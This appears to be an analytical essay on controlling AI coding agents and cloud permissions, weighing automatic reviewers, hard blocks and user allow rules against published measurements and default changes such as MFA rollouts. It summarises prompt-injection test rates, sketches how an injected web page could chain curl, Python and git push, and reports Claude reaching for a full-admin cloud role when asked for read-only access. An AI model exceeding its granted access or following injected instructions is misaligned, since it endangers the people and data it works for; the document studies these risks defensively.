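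Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. The reviewer made little difference in this test, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The risk could still be more than negligible, because repeated runs of one scenario probably tend to end the same way, and zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would be compatible with a success rate of up to 4%.

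The reviewer may have made more difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% with automatic review. But automatic review also keeps the sandbox, which may explain part of the drop. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This agrees with the experiment in which the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 testers did, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

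### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

The number of mistakes depends on the reviewer's error rates and on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10,000 actions include 10 dangerous ones, and that the March rates apply. The reviewer misses 17% of the dangerous actions, so about 2 pass. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Five in six of its roughly 48 blocks are therefore mistakes. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would still block about 40 harmless actions, but it would make fewer than one justified block on average.

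These mistakes do little harm as long as the agent responds by trying another approach. If every block went to a developer, most would be false alarms, and the developer might learn to override them as automatically as people approve prompts.

The first stage alone would let through 0.7 dangerous actions on average instead of 1.7, but it would block 849 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 809 of those mistaken blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. If each mistaken block wastes a minute, the second stage is worth using unless the average missed action does damage worth more than about 13 hours of work. Deleting a test database usually does less damage than that, but deleting the customer database does more, so a company would want a much more cautious reviewer for actions that could affect the customer database.

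The company also has many developers. If 3,000 people's agents each sent 100 actions a day to the reviewer, and 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would receive 300 dangerous actions a day and pass about 50. Most of those would do limited damage, but if even a tiny fraction reached live customer data, that would be too many over a year. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, but its own experiment with testers gives little reason to rely on such reviews alone.

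### What hard blocks cost

A hard block produces the same result for the same request every time, whatever the agent intends. An administrator can test it in advance, and a new model or a reworded task doesn't change the rule. But someone has to specify beforehand what to block. Dhuri's gate stopped all 11 requests because every forbidden route was on its list, and Dhuri notes that it doesn't help with boundaries a team can't list in advance. Deny lists in particular tend to have gaps, and Anthropic concedes about one of its own lists that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

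An allow list avoids this problem by blocking whatever its author didn't think to permit, but omissions then result in lost work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured that loss for 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only an approved list of internet addresses. The researchers didn't tell the agents about these limits, so an agent discovered one only when an action failed.

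Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. Without those seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Most of the losses came from tasks where the policy had broken the usual solution. On 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, the average success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On 32 where that solution failed but another was possible, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The agents rarely gave up and kept looking for another way until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, which helps explain the higher costs. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost across these 82 tasks, so the network and file limits added fairly little once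 those rights were gone.

Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hindered work, not how much harm they prevented, and many of their tasks involve installing software, which such policies make difficult. A security office could still use their method before imposing a block, by running each team's routine jobs under the new policy to see which ones fail. The privacy team's deletion job would fail at once, and the office could write an exception before the block interrupted anyone's work. The company could also describe the block in the rules file so that agents don't waste hours discovering it, although Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether that helps.

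### Matching the rule to the method

Written rules suit preferences that software can't define and whose violations are easy to notice and reverse, such as "leave unrelated code alone" or "write error messages a customer can understand." If the agent ignores either, a colleague can see the problem in the finished code before it reaches customers.

An automatic reviewer suits rules that depend on what the user asked for. "Delete only the files the user meant" and "do not send internal documents to a service the user never mentioned" both require interpretation, and no administrator could list every case in advance. The reviewer will sometimes mistake a vague request for permission, so the company must be able to tolerate some misses.

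Hard blocks suit rules that the company can define exactly and can't let anyone break even once. For example, database permissions can enforce "only the privacy team's deletion service may remove live customer records", and network rules can enforce "agents may connect only to approved internet addresses".

The rule against deleting production data needs more than one method, because database permissions protect only databases the company has identified as live. For an unclassified database, the reviewer can at least check whether the user requested the deletion, and the rules file can include an instruction to treat unfamiliar databases as live. Once a team classifies a database, the company can protect it with a hard block instead.

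## What developers and users grant when left to choose

In the experiments, researchers wrote the rules and planted the dangers. Outside the laboratory, developers and users have been setting their own limits on cloud storage, phone apps and coding agents for years. Outsiders can see some of these settings, which show what access people grant when nobody stops them, though usually not why.

### Storage that strangers can open

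A storage bucket is a top-level folder in the cloud with its own web address. Under AWS's division of duties, the customer who creates a bucket decides who may list, read, add or delete files in it. In a company of 200 teams, this decision would often fall to whichever team needed the bucket.

Cloud providers don't publish a list of storage buckets, so researchers can test a bucket only if they know its name, and there are about 10^101 possible names. For *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) first gathered names that had leaked into records of internet address lookups, search results and public code. They then trained password-guessing programs on those names, because people name buckets much as they choose passwords, joining familiar words such as "prod" and "test" to other characters. For each guess, the server's reply showed whether the bucket existed and whether a stranger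 could list its files.

They found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. The first row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts and is approximate. (The paper's text gives 13% for all three together, which doesn't match those counts.)

| | Amazon | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets whose files anyone could list | 9% | 12% | 7% |
| Number of these whose permissions were visible | 25,587 | 13,539 | 123 |
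| Of those, anyone could read the files | 73.9% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Of those, anyone could add files | 13.4% | 6.0% | 56.9% |

Many public buckets are public on purpose, because they hold websites or shared data. But 10.6% of them contained files whose names suggested sensitive contents, such as a private key or a database copy. Owners have much less reason to let strangers add files than read them, so the last row is better evidence of mistakes.

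That row covers only buckets whose permissions strangers could read, which were about a quarter of the public buckets at Amazon and one in 200 at Alibaba. Owners who left the permissions visible may have been careless about other settings too, so the shares for all public buckets could be lower. At Amazon, the 3,429 writable buckets are about 3% of all the public ones found, so the true share is at least that. The paper's most alarming figure, that strangers could change the permissions of 5% of "private" Amazon buckets, also covers only buckets with readable permissions. That 5% is 636 buckets, out of roughly 1.1 million private ones.

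Cable and colleagues blame Amazon's complicated permissions, which cover more than 100 actions, compared with 14 at Google and three settings at Alibaba. This would explain the 636 private buckets, since they found none like them at Google or Alibaba. But even with only three settings to choose from, the owners of 70 Alibaba buckets chose the one that lets anyone write.

Earlier researchers undercounted misconfigured buckets because of how they guessed names. When Cable and colleagues reran an earlier scanner, more than 99% of the buckets it found had names of three or four characters, whereas 98% of leaked names were longer. Vulnerable buckets also tended to have more complicated names than other public buckets, so a search for easy names missed them disproportionately. Cable and colleagues estimate that the earlier work understated the number of misconfigured buckets by a factor of up to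 5.8. Their own programs still had trouble with long random names, so they probably missed some too.

Strangers had left warnings or test files in 4,769 of the public buckets, and 46% of the owners kept uploading files afterwards, in some cases for years. Some of them may have seen the warning and not minded, but most probably never looked. This counts against local responsibility, because its supporters expect owners to notice and correct their mistakes.

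### Who finds an open bucket

An open cloud storage bucket does no harm if nobody finds it. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people find such buckets. The researchers put 112 open buckets with fake contents on Amazon's service in February 2022 and monitored them for six months. A visitor listed the files in one within 40 minutes. Buckets named after companies received visits from an average of 195 internet addresses each, compared with about one for the control buckets, most of which had random names that the researchers never published.

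Stealing files took longer than finding the buckets. The first successful download came after 27 days, so a central office that scanned for open buckets once a week would have closed all of these before anyone took a file. Owners couldn't have relied on AWS to alert them, since it warned the researchers about only four of 232 buckets across this experiment and a second one.

The second experiment, in October 2022, tested what visitors would do with stolen information. The researchers named 120 buckets after 60 large companies and put a document in each with login details for a server they controlled. Visitors from 182 internet addresses downloaded the document. Eight used the details to make more than 3,000 login attempts, and three of them tried all 1,000 possible versions of the password. One person wrote to the contact address to report the exposure and asked for a reward. Most visitors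 did nothing that proves bad intentions, but a single visitor like those eight could be enough to harm a company with an open bucket.

### More recent cloud measurements

Both studies predate AWS's decision in 2023 to block public access to new buckets by default. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, found in its 2024 *State of Cloud Security* that 1.48% of Amazon's storage buckets were effectively public, almost the same as the year before. The difference between that figure and the 9% in *Stratosphere* doesn't measure an improvement, because Cable and colleagues could find only buckets with leaked or guessable names. Public buckets are probably more likely than private ones to have their names leaked.

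Teams can leave permissions too open as well as storage. In AWS, a program gets its permissions by taking on a role, and Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had a role that AWS's AI services could take on and that carried seriously excessive permissions. Tenable sells products that find such problems, and a single such role is enough to count an organization toward the 18%. If a company has 200 teams, each with an independent 0.1% chance of creating one, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The figure is therefore compatible with 999 teams in 1,000 getting this right, though almost one company in five is still exposed.

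Agents now make some of these choices themselves. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt.

### Phone apps that requested too much

Developers sometimes request excessive permissions even when they try to avoid it. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues compared the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with those their code needed, and found that about a third of the apps requested more than they used. The researchers concluded that many developers were trying to follow least privilege but failing, partly because Android's documentation didn't explain clearly which operations needed which permission.

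Developers still make similar mistakes when they describe their own apps. Google Play requires them to declare what data an app collects and shares. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues examined these declarations for 1.1 million apps in *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2024) and found that some contradicted themselves. Some developers declared too little, which could be self-serving. Others declared too much, which is more likely to be confusion because it makes their apps look worse and gains them nothing.

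If confusion is the cause, holding developers responsible will help less than giving them better information. In Shavell's model, liability works by making people want to take more care, but a developer who has misread the documentation already wants to be careful.

### What Claude Code users allow

The makers of coding agents can observe local choices more directly, because they see how people use the program. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule for a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active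 users with a very broad rule could be 48% or about 24%.

Many people had also turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click by reflex. That may be true, since professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in Anthropic's experiment. But the 97% is poor evidence of reflexive approval, because nearly all prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 5,000 concerns a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.98%. Real users refuse about 150 times as many prompts, presumably for reasons that have little to do with safety, as with many of the 39% of plans they reject.

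The allow rules are more informative, because someone who creates one gives up the chance to refuse later. Anthropic has partly overridden that choice. While its automatic reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, since they would let commands skip the reviewer. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode, so the user can still decide whether they apply.

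### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This seems to show directly that leaving approval to users is more dangerous.

The sessions date from May and June 2026. A model graded each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, the score for deleting rows from a production database. The gap also appeared at the other severity cutoffs Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 7.

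Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual or reviewed sessions it flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 reviewed ones, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems could flag more reviewed sessions because the reviewer lets Claude work longer without stopping, and longer sessions contain more to flag.

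The users also chose their own mode, and all the accounts had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which companies with sensitive systems may be less willing to do. So the comparison is consistent with the reviewer being safer than manual approval, but doesn't establish that on its own.

### What experienced users do differently

The best evidence for local judgment comes from how people's behavior changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

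Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users did so in about 9%, which suggests that the experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises against requiring human approval of every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

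The same figures have more mundane explanations. A user who is asked to approve every command can refuse it then and has little need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when the prompts stop, even if the user pays no more attention than before. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the program to their preferences. People who had an early disaster with the agent may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

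People interrupted Claude most often to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the other common reasons that Anthropic lists is about danger. A developer watching for bad code may also notice a dangerous command, but can stop it only if it runs long enough, and deleting a database can take a second.

Data from outside Anthropic is less encouraging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. These developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They objected much more often after the agent had finished, following about 46% of their prompts. Objecting afterward works well for code, which a developer can revise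 before anyone uses it, but it is too late to prevent a deleted file or a leaked password.

Frequent objections also didn't keep security flaws out of the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. An automated scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in that code, nearly four times the rate of 0.12 when people had written all the code themselves. The rate was 0.15 when both had contributed. Yet developers interrupted and objected about equally often in all three kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other ways, and scanners raise false alarms.

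### Permissions in public settings files

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file contains one person's permissions for one project. Unlike the previous two sources, these files show exactly which commands people allow.

| Command that Claude could run without asking | What it does | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| find | Searches for files | 29.0% |
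| rm | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| curl | Downloads or sends data | 21.3% |
| git push | Sends code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| python | Runs any Python program | 14.5% |
| bash | Runs any shell command | 2.6% |

UpGuard is mainly concerned with how these permissions combine. An agent that has read a malicious web page could download a program with curl, run it with Python and push altered code to a repository that other people use. Each permission looks ordinary by itself, and the person who granted it may have been thinking only of the command on the screen.

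The sample is unusual because these files are meant to stay on the developer's machine, and careful developers usually tell Git to exclude them. The developers in the sample didn't, so they may be more casual than most or working on hobby projects where little is at stake.

Some of the figures also look worse than they are. UpGuard counts "find" as dangerous because the command has an option that runs other programs. But *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, according to Claude Code's documentation as of September 2026, a rule allowing "find" doesn't cover that option or the one for deleting files, so the agent still has to ask before using either. UpGuard also notes that only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, but a file without one doesn't necessarily allow everything, because in its standard mode Claude Code asks about a risky command that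 matches no rule.

Users' rules are broad partly because of the options Anthropic gives them. UpGuard explains that the allow rule Claude Code offers to create may cover a command with any arguments, so a user who wants to stop answering prompts about one Python script may end up allowing all Python scripts. The decision is still local in that the user could have refused the rule.

In September 2026, Kapner and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company Red Hat, scanned 3,171 repositories of configurations that people had published for others to see or reuse. Of these, 2,660 were complete agent setups. Only 67 of those setups (2.5%) had settings that let the agent run any shell command or gave it broad use of a command that can execute other programs. In 3.8% of setups, a skill (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular task) approved a broad range of tools in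 advance. At least one of these two kinds of grant appeared in 6.2% of setups.

The difference between 2.5% and UpGuard's figures is smaller than it looks. Many of the 2,660 setups contained no settings that could grant anything. Of the 533 that had settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points), 12.6% had a broad grant, close to UpGuard's 14.5% for Python alone. Kapner and colleagues also didn't count permission to delete files with rm or to push code, two of the most common entries in UpGuard's table. People may also take more care over a file they expect others to read, although neither study tested this.

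A less visible grant was more common. Of the setups that connected to MCP servers, 24.5% named a server's software package without specifying a version. The computer may then download the newest version, so the developer has in effect approved code that its publisher hasn't written yet. A permission prompt wouldn't reveal this, because the command that starts the server stays the same when the package changes. A central office could fix this fairly easily by keeping a list of approved versions, since the right version seldom depends on a team's work.

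The researchers found the repositories in places where people advertise agent tools, and excluded those with very little configuration. They don't claim their percentages apply to developers in general, and private company setups may look quite different.

### The same setting on two machines

All of these studies count permissions that could do harm, but their data can't show how many were unwise. Kapner and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume a broad grant is accidental. A settings file doesn't show whether the agent ran on a laptop with stored passwords or in a sandbox that the developer deleted an hour later.

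In the imaginary company, the research team might let its agent run any Python program in a sandbox that contains only test data and has no connection to the customer database. The worst likely outcome is that someone has to rebuild the sandbox, and the team avoids many prompts that it would probably have approved anyway. A developer on a product team could have the same permission in a settings file on a laptop that stores the password for the live database. UpGuard would count both files, but only the product developer's puts the other 199 teams at risk.

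Most of what agents do is also easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimates came from a model that had no record of what happened afterwards, and some of the actions were probably tests. But if the figure is roughly right, a developer who lets an agent act freely will usually have no reason to regret it.

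That experience can mislead people about the remaining 0.8%. If each of the company's 3,000 developers had an agent that took 100 such actions a day, about 2,400 of the 300,000 daily actions would be irreversible. Nearly all of those would be intended, and a developer could go for years without a bad one. Each developer's record would seem to justify a broad allow rule, even if the company had a serious accident every few months.

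Unlike the researchers, the company's IT department can read the allow rules on each laptop and check which passwords and access tokens are stored there. A broad rule on a machine that can't reach anything important needs no attention. If a laptop has both a broad rule and the password for live customer data, removing the password protects the database from every program on that laptop, and the developer can keep the rule.

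## What happened when a default was changed for everyone

Settings files show what people allow with the options they have, but not what they would do if the default changed. Platforms sometimes change a default for millions of accounts at once, which lets researchers compare results before and after. These comparisons need care because attackers and other defenses change over the same months, and platforms tend to switch their easiest customers first. Most published results also come from the company that made the change.

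### Two-step sign-in for personal accounts

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Google calls its version two-step verification, and it was off by default until 2021. Fortune (2021) reported in October that Google would automatically enroll 150 million accounts by the end of the year. Those users could turn it off, but people who publish videos on YouTube had to have it on by November 1 to access their channels.

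*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that Google enrolled more than 150 million people, required two-step verification for over 2 million YouTube creators, and saw 50% fewer compromised accounts "among those users". That wording suggests Google compared the same accounts before and after, but 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with "those not enrolled".

If Google compared the same accounts over time, some of the fall may have happened without enrollment. For example, if compromises among everyone else fell by 30% in the same period, enrolled accounts might have gone from 100 compromises to 70 anyway. Enrollment would then account only for the drop from 70 to 50, a reduction of about 29% rather than 50%. If Google compared enrolled accounts with the rest, the two groups probably differed from the start. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022)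 reports that Google enrolled only accounts that already had a suitable configuration, and people who keep their recovery details up to date may also choose better passwords.

In 2013, Microsoft made a second factor compulsory for personal accounts on services such as Outlook.com and Xbox. New users have 60 days to add one, such as a phone number or another email address. After that, Microsoft blocks sign-ins until they do. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80% and that customer retention rose by more than 5%, although teams inside the company had feared that people would hate the rule. The share of people who could recover an account after forgetting the password rose from 16% to more than 90%.

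These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so the fall in hacking could have other causes. The improvement in password recovery is more convincing because it is very large and because a registered phone number gives people a direct way to prove who they are.

### Security defaults for organizations

Microsoft couldn't impose the same rule on organizations, because they set their own sign-in policies. It tried persuasion instead, and in 2017 only 0.7% of monthly users had multi-factor authentication (MFA). In 2018 Microsoft made MFA free for every customer, but a year later the share was still 1.8%. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) estimates that only about 9% of organizations' users ever encountered MFA.

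In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on a package called "security defaults" for each new tenant (one organization's set of accounts). Everyone in the tenant has to register for multi-factor authentication (MFA), and Microsoft asks for the second factor mostly when someone uses a new device or app. The package also blocks older programs that can't handle MFA. An administrator can turn the whole package off.

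Microsoft at first didn't apply the defaults to existing customers because it wanted to avoid outages, Risky Biz News reported. In 2022 it began extending them to those customers, starting with tenants that had no sign-in policies of their own and weren't using the older programs. Administrators could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or refuse it. If the change went ahead, users had another 14 days to register.

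More than 80% of new tenants and 94% of existing ones kept Microsoft's security defaults. By 2023, use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) had risen to just over 37%, and security defaults accounted for more than half of it. Changes in work during the pandemic also contributed, but making MFA free had added only about one percentage point in a year, so the default clearly had a much larger effect than the price. The 94% is less impressive than it looks because Microsoft chose tenants that had never changed their security settings and so were unlikely to change this one.

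### Why customers on a secure default may differ from the rest

Microsoft also reports that tenants with security defaults have 80% fewer compromises, but its comparison group changed. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) compared them with all tenants. In 2023, Microsoft compared them with tenants that didn't have the defaults. These comparisons aren't equivalent. If half of all tenants had the defaults, a rate 80% below the overall average would be 89% below the rate for the other half.

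The larger problem is that the tenants Microsoft switched in 2022 were often smaller and simpler than the others. If every account had a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, with or without the defaults, a tenant with 10 accounts would have about a 1% chance of at least one compromise, and a tenant with 1,000 accounts would have a 63% chance. If Microsoft counted compromised tenants without adjusting for size, small tenants would look much safer even if the defaults did nothing.

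Microsoft also started with tenants that didn't use older sign-in programs. Weinert reports that blocking those programs is associated with a 67% lower risk of compromise, so some of the benefit may have existed before the switch. Other differences make the defaults look less effective. Many small organizations have no IT staff, and Weinert says they are often the most vulnerable. The comparison group also includes large companies with stricter policies of their own. The defaults almost certainly reduce compromises, since a stolen password is less useful when the thief also needs the victim's phone, but the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

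Weinert's other well-known figure, that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lack MFA, also depends on who uses it. When only 1.8% of users had MFA, about 98% of hacked accounts would have lacked it even if MFA gave no protection. People who turn it on voluntarily may be more careful in other ways, so their experience doesn't show what happens when a company turns it on for everyone.

In 2022, Microsoft extended the defaults in stages, so some suitable tenants had them while others were still waiting. Comparing the two groups over the same months would have removed most of these differences, but Microsoft reported no such comparison in its announcements.

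### A second lock on Amazon's storage

AWS's *Heads-Up* points out that Amazon's storage buckets had always been private until their owners opened them, although people often describe the change of April 2023 as making new ones private by default. The change added a second safeguard, called Block Public Access. AWS now rejects any request to open a new bucket to the public until the owner turns this safeguard off, so a single careless setting can no longer expose the files. AWS also turned off access control lists, an older way of sharing individual files that had made permissions harder to follow.

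Since 2018, buckets created in AWS's web console had blocked public access by default. The 2023 change extended this default to buckets created by scripts and other programs, which matters in a company where software sets up most of the storage. AWS (2023) finished the change in all regions by April 28 but left existing buckets as they were, as it had announced in *Advanced Notice* (2022).

AWS's announcements contain no figures on the outcome, and outside measurements can't easily supply them. Datadog found almost the same share of public buckets in 2024 as a year earlier, but that share includes old buckets that the change didn't affect. If 1.5% of old buckets are public, the new default reduces this to 0.5% for new ones, and new buckets make up a fifth of the total, then the overall share is 1.3%. A two-thirds reduction among new buckets would barely change the overall share, so a useful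 study would have to compare buckets created just before April 2023 with those created just after.

The change mostly meant extra work for legitimate users. Someone who wants to host a public website must first turn off the setting that blocks public access, and programs that rely on the old access control lists fail on new buckets. In a support question titled *Upload to AWS S3 bucket permissions*, a user of the deployment tool Octopus explained that its built-in upload step required one of those lists, even though AWS recommended disabling them. The user could keep the tool working by turning the lists back on, but that meant giving up a protection.

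### Snowflake's move from advice to a requirement

Until July 2024, each user of Snowflake's cloud database decided whether to turn on MFA. Administrators could switch it off for someone who had lost a phone, but they couldn't require it. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), a former Snowflake administrator recalls having to ask colleagues repeatedly to enroll.

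In April 2024 thieves began signing in to Snowflake customers' databases with stolen passwords. Mandiant, a security company that investigated, found that the thieves had potentially exposed the data of up to 165 organizations, CyberScoop reported. Ticketmaster and the bank Santander were among the companies that confirmed thefts. Malware on computers outside Snowflake had collected most of the passwords, some as early as 2020. According to TechTarget, the credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had already been exposed, and the affected databases did not require multi-factor authentication.

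Snowflake replied that it had found no evidence of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its own platform, and that the thieves had targeted users who signed in with only a password. ITPro's *Snowflake data breach claims spark war of words over culpability* describes this as blaming customers. The security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike supported Snowflake's account of the facts. That account also fits the usual division of duties in the cloud, where the customer controls who has access. Customers had other protections available, such as accepting connections only from trusted network addresses, and some had kept the same passwords for years.

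Snowflake's argument wrongly treats a customer as one person who chose to leave MFA off. The people responsible for security at these companies often wanted it on, but Snowflake had given the choice to individual users. On June 2, 2024, Snowflake advised its customers to "Enforce Multi-Factor Authentication on all accounts", five weeks before it released the setting that let administrators do this. If a company with 500 users persuades 95% of them to enroll, a thief can still get into the database with any one of the other 25 users' passwords.

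A thief also got into demonstration accounts that belonged to a former Snowflake employee. Unlike the company's main systems, these accounts lacked MFA. They contained no sensitive data, but the break-in shows that even a company that understands the risk well can miss an account when MFA isn't compulsory.

Snowflake then moved in stages to requiring MFA. In July 2024 it let administrators require MFA and began reminding users who didn't have it, though they could dismiss the reminder for three days. Customer accounts created from October 2024 required MFA by default for human users. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* describes the remaining stages.

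| Period | New requirement | Who could still use only a password |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2024 | None, but administrators can impose MFA | Users whose administrator didn't impose it |
| From October 2024 | MFA by default for people in new accounts | People in most existing accounts, and programs |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | MFA for everyone using the web interface | People signing in through other tools, and older programs |
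| May to July 2026 | MFA for all new users, and no passwords for new programs | Existing users of other tools, and existing programs |
| August to October 2026 | MFA for all users, and no passwords for any program | Trial accounts and "reader" accounts |

In December 2024 Snowflake planned to finish its MFA rollout by November 2025 and to override any customer policy that made MFA optional. It then withdrew an early version of the web requirement, which its documentation lists as "temporarily disabled", and replaced it with a later one. In October 2025, after customers complained that the timetable was too complex, Snowflake set the final date at October 2026, 11 months later than originally planned and about two and a half years after the thefts began. Administrators could also ask for an extension under this timetable, according to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026).

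Customers' existing systems help explain the delays. Many companies had reports and nightly jobs that signed in with a password, and a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) acknowledges that large customers often have a complicated mix of people and programs to sort out. Someone had to find each program that used a password and switch it to a stronger method, such as a pair of cryptographic keys.

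Keboola, a company that runs data pipelines on Snowflake, warned its customers in *Action Required* that any job still using a password would fail. Neither Keboola nor its customers could ask for an exception. Some passwords were hard to find because Keboola's platform used them internally and nobody had signed in with them for months. Keboola set its own deadlines in September 2026 instead of August so that jobs wouldn't break while the people who could fix them were on vacation.

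No published figures show how much safer Snowflake's customers became. When Cybersecurity Dive asked in December 2024 how many customers used MFA, Snowflake declined to answer. But there is less doubt about how the rule works than about most of the evidence here, because a thief who has only the password can't get into an account it covers. Thieves may instead steal keys or trick people into approving a sign-in, so thefts could fall by less than the number the rule blocks.

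### Text messages and call logs on Google Play

In October 2018, Google announced that apps on Google Play could access text messages and call logs only if they were the user's default app for messages or calls, with a few exceptions. Until then, phone users could decide whether to grant that access to any app that requested it. Google began removing apps that broke the rule from the store in early 2019.

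Google reported in early 2020 that the number of apps with this access had fallen by 98%. This shows that Google enforced the rule, which is unsurprising because it can remove apps that break it. It doesn't show how many of those apps had misused the data, or whether the ones that had misused it had switched to another method.

The rule also removed features that people wanted. Developers of call recorders and anti-theft apps complained about having to drop functions their customers relied on. Tasker, an app that lets people program their phones to react to events such as an incoming text, faced the same problem. After its developer protested publicly, Google added an exception for automation apps. Tasker had a large and vocal following, and a less popular app with an equally good reason might not have received the same exception.

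### The new default in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default for approval before most risky actions. On August 14, Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging those customers for the reviewer's extra processing. Users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can set a different default or disable the reviewer.

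People who had already chosen a different default kept it, although some were asked once whether to switch. A user who had made bypass mode the default, the mode with the least protection, therefore didn't move to the reviewer automatically. Microsoft's 2022 rollout had a similar gap because it targeted organizations that had never changed their settings and left alone those that had changed them badly.

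Anthropic treated larger customers more cautiously. It kept the reviewer optional for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, so that administrators could examine the change first. In August Anthropic planned to make the reviewer their default within about a month. On October 22 it announced that the reviewer would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organizations.

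Anthropic updated its announcement in October, but its safety figures still date from before the switch, as does its finding that Team and Enterprise customers who used the reviewer submitted about 25% more code changes. Those customers had chosen to use it, and teams that adopt new features early may already have been getting more out of Claude. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block, but this doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

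A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because people's habits were already changing quickly. In June, about half of command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It would have reached about 60% by mid-August without any change of default. New models also arrive every few months, so a fall in accidents might be due to a better model.

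Anthropic could address this problem by comparing Team customers with Enterprise customers, whose default changed later. Suppose that serious accidents per 100,000 sessions fell from 40 to 20 among Team customers after August 14, and from 50 to 40 among Enterprise customers who still had the old default. Enterprise accidents fell by 10 without the switch, so the best estimate of its effect on Team customers is a fall of 10, not 20. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which Anthropic could check by looking at the months before August. Anthropic has the data for this comparison, and the result would be more informative than anything it has published about the switch.

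### Defaults that people can change and limits that they can't

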